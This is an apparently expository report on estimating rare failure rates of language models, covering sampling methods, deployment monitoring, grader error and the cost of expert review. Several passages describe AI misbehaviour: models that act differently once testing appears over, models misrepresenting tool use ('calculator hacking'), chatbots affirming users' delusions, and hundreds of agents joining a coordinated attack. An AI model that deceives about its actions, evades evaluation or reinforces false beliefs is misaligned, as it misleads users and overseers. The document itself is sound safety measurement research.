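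Schwarzer and Niekum object to importance sampling for a different reason. It deliberately causes many failures during the test, which is acceptable when the failures are offensive sentences but could be dangerous if they are severe.

### Probabilities as low as one in a billion

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with methods that never look for a failing input. Wu and Hilton call the general task low probability estimation. They used small language models with one, two or four layers so they could find the true probabilities by brute force.

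The researchers generated random strings from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and ran each model on 4.3 billion strings from each source. They counted a "failure" when the model's most likely next token was a chosen target token. For each model and source, they picked 256 target tokens with failure probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. For a target with a probability of 1 in a million, that many random samples would include no failures 94% of the time.

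Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of importance sampling. The first chooses the token at each position in the string separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. The second moves through possible strings by replacing one token at a time, and visits strings more often if the target scores highly on them. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

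The alternative, activation extrapolation, starts from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The simpler version measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each random string, fits a curve based on the normal distribution to those gaps, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes. The more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activations from each string into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 strings, this produces 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them in which the target token has the highest score.

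This would be very worthwhile if the two parts were independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Engineers similarly assumed independence when they multiplied the failure rates of separately written programs.

Both kinds of importance sampling gave better estimates than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and the simple curve was barely better than guessing one constant for every target. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop activation methods, because importance sampling depends on finding failing inputs. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but estimating the output's probability is easy if you treat the function as random. A model that misbehaved only when it detected that testing was over might pose a similar problem.

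### How the choice of penalty changes the ranking

Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates compared with overestimates.

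They added a new method based on splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of random activations reach the first level, and a tenth of those at each level reach the next, then one in a billion reaches the ninth. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly, while keeping them plausible for the model. Researchers therefore don't have to wait for a one-in-a-billion event to happen by chance.

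On the same benchmark, importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest targets, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated, especially for those targets. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its errors were usually overestimates.

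Parulekar and Liu conclude that the right method depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A developer checking for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that overestimates failure rates to one that underestimates them. But the developer can't rely on that method to tell which of two models is safer unless it overestimates both rates by the same factor.

Even the true probabilities in this benchmark are uncertain at the lowest end. At a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion strings contain only about four failures, which gives a standard error of 48%. The errors of the estimates are much larger, often a factor of ten or more. A larger worry is that the new method relies on a fitted distribution of activations, which may include activations that no actual text could produce. The method also hasn't been shown to work on models with more than four layers or on failures longer than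 a single token.

### Whole harmful responses

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole responses from five models with published weights. They criticised the Anthropic forecasts' use of fixed target sentences and instead estimated the probability of any harmful response to a query. They first sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

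Angell and colleagues create a less safe copy of a model by adding a fixed adjustment to its activations that makes refusals less likely. To prevent extreme importance weights, they keep the copy close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities or by letting the original finish a response that the copy has started. Their estimates mostly agreed with those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. To estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, they needed only 500 responses, whereas 500 responses sampled directly would contain no failures 95% of the time.

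Some of their estimates are far lower. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of failure was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with 10,000 direct samples. An estimate that low could also mean that the altered copy missed the most likely kind of failure.

Rewording a request could greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Grok-3 wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, none designed to defeat a safeguard. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

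Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This supports the extreme-value approach, but the test was easy because the larger set had only 2.3 times as many queries and the random split probably put rewordings of the same requests in both sets.

### Scoring failures automatically

All these methods need a program to identify failures, because people can't read millions of responses. A keyword count misses harmful answers that use other words and wrongly includes refusals that mention the keyword. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the judge and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

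When failures are very rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make the estimated failure rate far too high. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in a million times, and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. The estimate will be about 100 times too high however many responses the testers collect. They could reread the flagged responses, but only about 1 in 100 would be a real failure.

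A judge with that false-alarm rate would also flag at least one response for 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each, even if the model never did anything harmful. The judge's actual false-alarm rate was probably much lower, at least for some models. Only 18% of requests produced a flagged response from Olmo-3-7B, so if false alarms were equally likely on every request, the judge wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's responses. But even that error rate would be 20 times the rate of a failure that happens once in a million responses.

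## Rare failures counted in deployed AI systems

After a model is released, each user conversation can serve as a trial. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day takes about 43 minutes to reach the 3 million trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. These trials come from real use, so the developer no longer has to guess how people will use the model. But another language model has to grade the conversations, and its mistakes become the main source of error.

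### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, which the news site The Decoder also used in its calculation.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
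| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added up. The rows count people who may need help, not failures by ChatGPT, which would be poor responses such as agreeing with a delusion. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in the first two areas and about 80% in the third. It doesn't give the rates before and after the update, so outsiders can't work out how many poor responses remain.

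OpenAI also tested the update on conversations chosen because they were likely to cause poor responses. The share of poor responses fell from 73% to 8% (an 89% reduction) for psychosis and similar problems, and from 50% to 3% (a 94% reduction) for emotional reliance. Both reductions are larger than those OpenAI measured in real use. For suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 23% to 9% (a 61% reduction), close to the reduction in real use. A test on hard cases can therefore exaggerate an improvement, and OpenAI warns that the error rates from this test don't represent ordinary traffic.

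OpenAI cautions that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results significantly, and that its estimates may change materially. Deciding which users show signs of psychosis or mania is much harder than sampling enough of them. A random sample of a million users would contain about 700 with such signs, a count with a margin of error of about 7%.

Experts also find the responses hard to judge. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 of them for OpenAI and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If every response has a correct grade and two clinicians make independent mistakes at the same rate, each is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. These were difficult cases, and clinicians might agree more often on ordinary ones.

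### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed their moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that intelligence agencies were following them, and in others it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest.

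A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each type of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. The "moderate or severe" column is approximate because it is based on the number of conversations the researchers grouped and summarised.

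| Type of risk | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements handed over | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.5% | None found |
| Decisions or actions handed over | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the first rate, about 76,000 of a service's 100 million daily conversations would have a severe risk of false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which are shares of users and messages, not conversations.

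The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people may regret a decision without returning to tell Claude. Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unknown failures from how users respond. This method should work for mistakes that users notice, but a count of complaints would miss many of the failures in the Claude study.

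To check the grader, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the risks and four for related factors such as the user's vulnerability. The grader gave the same rating as this person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Moderate and severe are one level apart, so the 96% figure doesn't rule out confusion between them. For false beliefs, moderate ratings were about five times as common as severe ones. If the grader had wrongly raised a tenth of the moderate cases to severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe ratings.

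Sharma and colleagues also found that the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe. Correcting for this would raise the rates by about 14%. They warn against treating their results as highly precise estimates.

### The false-alarm floor

Suppose a model fails in 0.05% of conversations. A grader recognises 80% of the failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable conversations (its false-alarm rate). In a million conversations there are 500 failures, and the grader flags 400 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,500 acceptable conversations. In total it flags 0.14% of all conversations, nearly three times the true failure rate, and 71% of its flags are wrong.

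If the model never failed, the grader would still flag 0.1% of conversations. These false alarms make improvements harder to detect, because halving the true failure rate would reduce the share of flagged conversations by only 14%.

A developer who knows how accurate the grader is can correct for its mistakes. Let p be the true failure rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and q the share of conversations that the grader flags. The flags consist of real failures and false alarms:

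q = sp + f(1 − p)

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = p(s − f), so

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

With the figures above, this is (0.0014 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001) = 0.0005, which is the true rate of 0.05%.

The correction works badly when q and f are close, because a small error in f is then large relative to the difference between them. The table shows how the result changes for a flagged share of 0.14% when the developer assumes different false-alarm rates.

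| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.11% |
| 0.08% | 0.075% |
| 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 0.12% | 0.025% |
| 0.14% | About zero |
| 0.15% | −0.013% |

An error of a fifth in the false-alarm rate changes the estimated failure rate by half, and overestimating the false-alarm rate by more than about two-fifths makes the estimate negative. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less, since assuming any value from 60% to 100% gives a failure rate between 0.04% and 0.07%.

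To get a corrected failure rate that is accurate to within 20%, the developer has to know the grader's false-alarm rate to within about 8%. That takes about 600 false alarms, so people would have to check about 600,000 acceptable conversations. People could get the same precision without the grader by labeling about 192,000 random conversations.

Having people reread the conversations the grader flagged is far cheaper. Reading 240 of them is enough to estimate the share of correct flags, 29% in this example, to within 20% of its true value. Multiplying that share by the 0.14% of conversations that were flagged gives 0.04%, and dividing by the grader's sensitivity gives a failure rate of 0.05%. Readers' mistakes have a limited effect on the estimate. If they misjudge 15% of the real failures and 15% of the false flags, they will count 490 real failures per million conversations instead of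 400. Rereading doesn't reveal how many failures the grader missed, so the developer still needs a separate estimate of the grader's sensitivity.

Privacy can prevent researchers from checking a grader by reading the conversations it rated. In the Claude study, nobody read the raw conversations, and the researchers checked their grader on 50 conversations that users had submitted with feedback. That sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if all 50 had been harmless and the grader had flagged none of them, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 6%, about 80 times the 0.076% of conversations that the grader rated severe for false beliefs.

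The small screening model helps limit false positives, because it discarded 93% of the conversations before they reached the grader. But if the grader wrongly rated just 1% of the remaining conversations as severe, those errors would make up 0.07% of the whole sample, which is nearly the entire measured rate. Summaries of the flagged conversations suggest that many fit the description, although a language model wrote the summaries too. Some flags were clearly wrong, as when a scale meant to find users who treated Claude as their master also flagged users who made Claude call them master.

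### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers can also use traffic from one model to estimate how often the next will fail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They then used a grader to detect 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. They checked each forecast after release by running the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

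For prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests on hard prompts. The replays were less successful at forecasting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the replay forecasts were more accurate on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour than assuming the previous model's rate would continue, and had no overall advantage. The replays did better on the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where their forecasts were more accurate for 8 of 11.

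The largest forecasting error was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

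A good forecast doesn't show that the grader is right, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the figure used to check it. Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 but the replays give a rate of only 1. If the grader adds 20 false alarms per 100,000 to each, the figures become 30 and 21, and a tenfold error looks like a difference of less than a third. Williams and colleagues had checked their graders earlier but say the measurements may be imperfect.

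Outsiders can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection used in the tests on toxic prompts. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. That is accurate enough for an independent researcher to make a rough check, at least for ordinary chat.

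### Failures with a common cause

Perfect grading doesn't make trials independent, because copies of a model share the same weaknesses and agents that communicate can also lead one another into the same failure. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a single attack, which the research group METR investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

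Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one agent's failure makes another's no more likely, and 1 if all the agents always fail or succeed together. If each of n agents fails with probability p, the variance of the observed failure rate is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent agents. The bracket adds the effect of every agent's correlation with the other n − 1. The effective sample size is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance:

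effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 1,200 agents and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,200 / 120.9, or about 10. The correlation is only an illustration, since one incident is not enough to estimate it. Adding more agents to the same group would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10 here. Separate groups would help much more. If the 1,200 agents worked in 120 groups of ten, with no contact between groups and no other common cause of failure, they would be equivalent to about 630 independent trials.

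Suppose a developer runs 1,200 agents together and none fails. If the agents fail independently, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.25% on the failure rate. If correlation between the agents reduces the effective sample size to 10, the bound rises to 30%. This figure is rough because the formula for effective sample size matches the variance of the results, not the probability of seeing no failures. With the same correlation, the beta-binomial, a standard model in which the failure rate varies smoothly from group to group, gives a bound of about 7%, which is 27 times the bound for independent agents.

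Much weaker correlations matter in large samples of conversations. A correlation of 0.0001 between all the conversations in a week would reduce the 1.5 million in the Claude study to an effective sample of about 10,000. For a failure rate of 0.076%, a correlation that small means that the rate typically rises or falls by about a third from one week to the next. A change that size could easily happen if the developer changes the model's instructions or a news event changes what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models. A sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week can therefore give a very precise estimate of that week's failure rate but a poor estimate of the next week's.

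### Harm before anyone can count it

The main objection to counting failures in deployed systems is that the failures have already harmed people by the time they are counted. The Australian Psychological Society reported OpenAI's figures alongside a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided their teenager to take his own life.

The number of failures needed to detect a given increase in the failure rate doesn't depend on how rare the failures are. Suppose a developer knows the old model's failure rate exactly and releases a new model that fails twice as often. By the time the old model would have failed 10 times, the new one will have failed about 20 times. A count of 16 or more would be a statistically significant increase, and the new model has an 84% chance of reaching it. A larger service reaches this point sooner, but about 20 people will still have experienced the failure.

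An inaccurate grader increases the number of failures that occur before a rise in the failure rate is detected. With the grader from the earlier example and an old failure rate of 0.05%, detecting a doubling with 80% power takes about 59,000 conversations. The new model will fail in about 59 of them, about 30 more than the old model would have.

Counting failures in deployment can catch some that every other method misses. Sheahan argues that some unknown problems inevitably appear only under the full range of real use. OpenAI could not have measured its 65% reduction in poor responses without observing real conversations. The method is reasonable for failures that do limited harm and that the developer can correct quickly. It is a poor way to discover whether a model will help somebody cause a disaster, because the first case the developer observes may already have caused one.

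Replaying old conversations avoids part of this problem, because no user receives the new model's responses. Agents are harder to replay safely, because an agent with access to real systems could do damage during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the agent's tools. When the simulating model had enough information about the original session, another model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

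Williams and colleagues point out that a replay of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. The chance is about 10%. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such catastrophes on its first day.

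## Expert hours needed when every output is equally likely to be reviewed

Most studies of deployed models rely on AI graders because people read too slowly and cost too much. Experts could instead grade the outputs through uniform review, in which every output is equally likely to be examined, regardless of its risk. If an expert takes 5 minutes to judge an output and earns $100 an hour, they can review 12 outputs an hour at $8.33 each.

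By the rule of three, bounding a failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews without a failure. At five minutes per review and $100 an hour, that is 2,500 hours of work, or a year and a quarter for one full-time expert, and it costs $250,000. A bound of 1 in a million takes 3 million reviews, 250,000 hours and $25 million. The table gives the hours and cost for three review times.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean reviews | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each | 1 hour each |
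|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours, $500 | 25 hours, $2,500 | 300 hours, $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours, $5,000 | 250 hours, $25,000 | 3,000 hours, $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours, $50,000 | 2,500 hours, $250,000 | 30,000 hours, $3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours, $500,000 | 25,000 hours, $2.5 million | 300,000 hours, $30 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50,000 hours, $5 million | 250,000 hours, $25 million | 3 million hours, $300 million |

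The last column applies to long records, such as the transcript of an AI agent's work on a task. If the failure rate is per action instead of per task, an hour spent on a transcript with 60 actions covers 60 trials. But actions in one transcript depend on each other, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent actions.

These costs assume that reviewers find no failures. To bound the failure rate at one in a million even if reviewers find one failure, a developer has to plan for about 4.74 million reviews, which cost $39.5 million.

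### Pay and review times

A rate of $100 an hour is realistic for professionals. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms that recruit them at that rate or more for tasks such as reviewing AI-generated work. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that one of these platforms, Mercor, claimed an average of $86 an hour in January 2026. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor gave an average of $111 later in the year, and lists $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* estimates an average of $31 for AI trainers in general. Most of these figures come from job adverts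 or from Mercor, and Dagens PS reports that some workers elsewhere earn far less than the adverts promise.

The developer also pays the platform. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor's customers spend. At those rates, a $100 wage costs the developer $143 to $167, and the test costs $36 million to $42 million instead of $25 million.

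Reviewers' hourly pay affects the total cost less than the failure rate does. The one-in-a-million test would cost about $7.8 million with general AI trainers at $31 an hour and $100 million with attorneys at $400 an hour, 13 times as much. Testing for a failure rate of 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 multiplies the cost by 100.

Review times vary with the material. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), radiologists read 100 mammogram cases in about three hours, or 1.8 minutes each. At an ordinary pace, a reviewer can read roughly 1,200 words in five minutes, but that leaves no time to check a citation or run code. In an hour, a reviewer can read about 14,000 words, which may be only part of a long agent transcript.

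Some reviewers also take shortcuts by using AI, so the developer pays an expert's rate for an AI's grading. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, and that a spokeswoman said some had been caught using AI to critique the AI.

### Finding failures to train on

Developers also want examples of a failure so that they can train a model to avoid it or a filter to catch it. If the failure happens once in a million outputs, experts have to review a million on average to find one example, which costs $8.3 million. Collecting 100 examples takes about 100 million reviews, 8.3 million hours and $833 million, which is 33 times the cost of the zero-failure test at the same rate. Because the number of failures varies by chance, a developer who wants to be 95% sure of getting at least 100 would need to plan for 117 million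 reviews.

Collecting examples of more common failures is feasible. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting 100 examples takes about 8,300 expert hours and costs $830,000. At 1 in 10,000, both the hours and the cost are ten times higher. For hour-long agent transcripts, collecting 100 examples of a one-in-a-million failure would take 100 million hours and cost $10 billion.

Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day. The $25 million test would cost about as much as Mercor pays out in six days, and the 100 training examples about as much as it pays out in seven months. Hiring that many experts would also be difficult. Mercor's chief executive says AI developers already want three to four times as much work as the company can supply.

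Reviews of acceptable outputs provide no examples of the rare failure. The experts' ratings can still improve a model in other ways, but a developer would hardly pay for 100 million reviews for that reason alone.

### The prevalence effect

An expert who reviews 12 outputs an hour for 2,000 hours a year reviews 24,000 outputs a year, and will see a one-in-a-million failure about once every 42 years. People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in searches of images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

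Evans and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammogram cases with visible cancers and 50 without into the normal screening work of an urban hospital, slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each test case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing that it wasn't a real patient's. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer.

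The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the difference, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

The usual explanation is that people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one. That should also reduce false alarms, which fell from 27% to 20% in this study, although the fall wasn't statistically significant. The fall also seems too small to explain all the missed cancers. In the standard model of detection, where the evidence from healthy and diseased cases forms two overlapping bell curves, a change in caution of that size would lower detection from 88% to about 83%, but detection fell to 70%. With only 50 healthy cases, the mismatch could be due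 to chance. It could also be due to other differences between a clinic and a laboratory, as Evans and colleagues accept.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other items didn't clearly change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices, so hiring experts may not remove the problem.

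The effect may be smaller for people who review AI outputs. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when the experimenter told people after every image whether they had been right, which seldom happens in real reviews. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts than big ones, possibly because weaker results went unpublished. But most of the studies used targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%, so they provide little direct evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 outputs or less often.

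The best evidence on rarer targets comes from a phone game in which players search X-rays of luggage for 78 banned items. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) found that detection fell steadily as the logarithm of an item's frequency fell. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. A one-in-a-million failure is probably at least 1,000 times rarer than most of these items were.

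Players of a phone game have less at stake than professionals, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. But Mitroff's explanation, that searchers give less attention to items they rarely see, could easily apply to an expert checking for a long list of possible failures.

Long sessions probably make detection worse, though the effect of fatigue is hard to separate from the effect of rarity. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports an experiment in which people watched simulated video from several security cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred. If one AI output in a million fails, an expert would review outputs in such sessions for years without seeing a failure.

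Researchers have found few ways to help people detect rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts of common targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare ones, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that inserting known targets into screening work did no better than having two people screen each case.

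### What reviewers' mistakes add to the bill

If a reviewer recognises a share s of true failures, a trial produces a recognised failure with probability sp instead of p. The 95% bound then requires

n = 3 / (s × p)

reviews without a recognised failure, so the sample grows by a factor of 1/s. Collecting training examples takes 1/s times as many reviews as well. The table applies this to a failure rate of 1 in a million, using detection rates from the mammography study and the luggage game.

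| Reviewer's sensitivity | Reviews for the 95% bound | Hours | Cost | Cost of 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 million | 250,000 | $25 million | $830 million |
| 88% (mammograms, laboratory) | 3.4 million | 284,000 | $28 million | $950 million |
| 70% (mammograms, normal work) | 4.3 million | 357,000 | $36 million | $1.2 billion |
| 27% (rarest items in luggage) | 11.1 million | 926,000 | $93 million | $3.1 billion |

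A developer has to measure the sensitivity before making this correction, usually by planting known failures among the outputs. The 70% figure comes from 50 cancers, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 82%. Over that range, establishing the bound takes 3.7 million to 5.4 million reviews. The planted failures have to stay rare, because reviewers who frequently see them will recognise more of them than they would in normal work. With 100 planted among 3 million outputs, each full-time expert would see one about every 15 months.

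Having two experts read every output is an inefficient way to make up for missed failures. If each recognises 70% of failures and they miss them independently, at least one of them will recognise 91%. Establishing the bound then takes 3.3 million outputs and 6.6 million reviews, and costs $55 million. Reading 4.3 million outputs once each gives the same bound for $36 million. A hospital reads mammograms twice because it wants to find each patient's cancer, whereas a developer measuring a failure rate can draw more outputs. Double reading makes sense for the developer when one expert never recognises a certain kind of failure and another expert would.

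In a million outputs with one true failure, a reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 10,000 outputs. The 3 million reviews in the zero-failure test would produce about 30,000 wrong flags. Checking each for another 5 minutes takes 2,500 hours, which adds only 1% to the reviewing time.

The harder part is judging all 30,000 flags correctly, because the test fails if experts confirm even one wrong flag as a failure. If the second readers also make a 1% error, they will confirm 300 of the wrong flags. Third readers will reduce these to three, and the test needs a fourth reading to have a good chance of clearing them all. But if a failure counts only when all four readers agree, and each recognises 70% of failures, they will confirm just 24%. The bound then takes 12.5 million outputs and costs more than $100 million. Spending an hour on the second reading of each flag is cheaper,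 at $3 million, or 12% of the cost of the original test.

A second reading works better when the failure is clear. The two people who first labelled each story snippet for Ziegler and colleagues disagreed on 0.4% of the snippets, while the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's responses to distressed users for OpenAI in 2025 disagreed on about a quarter of the responses. Experts will probably agree less often on outputs that one of them has already flagged than on ordinary outputs, because flagged outputs are likely to include many borderline cases.

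Rereading a flagged output takes little time, so developers can accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Suppose bursts of planted failures raise the share of failures a reviewer catches from 70% to 88%, but also raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. If each second look takes 5 minutes, the cost of the one-in-a-million test falls from $36 million to $29 million.

### Letting a model choose what experts read

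A developer can save most of these hours by having an AI grader read every output and pass only the suspicious ones to experts. If the grader flags 1% of 3 million outputs, experts read 30,000 of them in 2,500 hours, for $250,000 instead of $25 million. But no expert checks the other 99%, which contain every failure the grader missed.

Experts can audit the unflagged outputs by running another zero-failure test on a random sample of them. The sample size depends on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out, and hardly at all on the number of unflagged outputs. Suppose the grader has checked 10 million outputs and left 9.9 million unflagged.

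| Rate to rule out in the remainder | Audit reviews | Hours | Cost | Failures that could remain among 9.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | $250,000 | 990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 | $2.5 million | 99 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250,000 | $25 million | 10 |

Experts take about 8,300 hours to read the 100,000 flagged outputs, which costs $830,000. Suppose they confirm 400 failures. If they then audit 30,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures, the remainder could still contain up to 990, more than twice as many as they confirmed. Showing that the grader missed at most 40 failures, a tenth of the number confirmed, takes about 740,000 audit reviews and costs $6.2 million. If the goal is to show that the failure rate in the remainder is at most 1 in a million, the audit costs $25 million, and the grader does not reduce the cost of the test.

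Measuring the grader's sensitivity seems to reduce the number of reviews needed. Suppose reviewers check 30,000 random outputs and find no failures, which bounds the model's failure rate at 1 in 10,000. Suppose the grader then flags all of 299 known failures, which bounds the share it misses at 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one unflagged failure per million outputs, from about 30,300 reviews. The combined confidence is at least 90%, since each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

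However, the 299 known failures have to be typical of those in real use. If the model fails once in 10,000 outputs, collecting that many by uniform review takes about 3 million reviews, which is the number the grader was meant to avoid. Developers can instead write failures themselves or prompt the model to produce them, but they then have to assume that the grader recognises natural failures as well as these.

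Some recent graders raise few false alarms. If a grader flagged only 0.05% of outputs, the share of traffic that Anthropic's production filter flags, experts would have to read about 5,000 flagged outputs out of 10 million, which would take roughly 420 hours.

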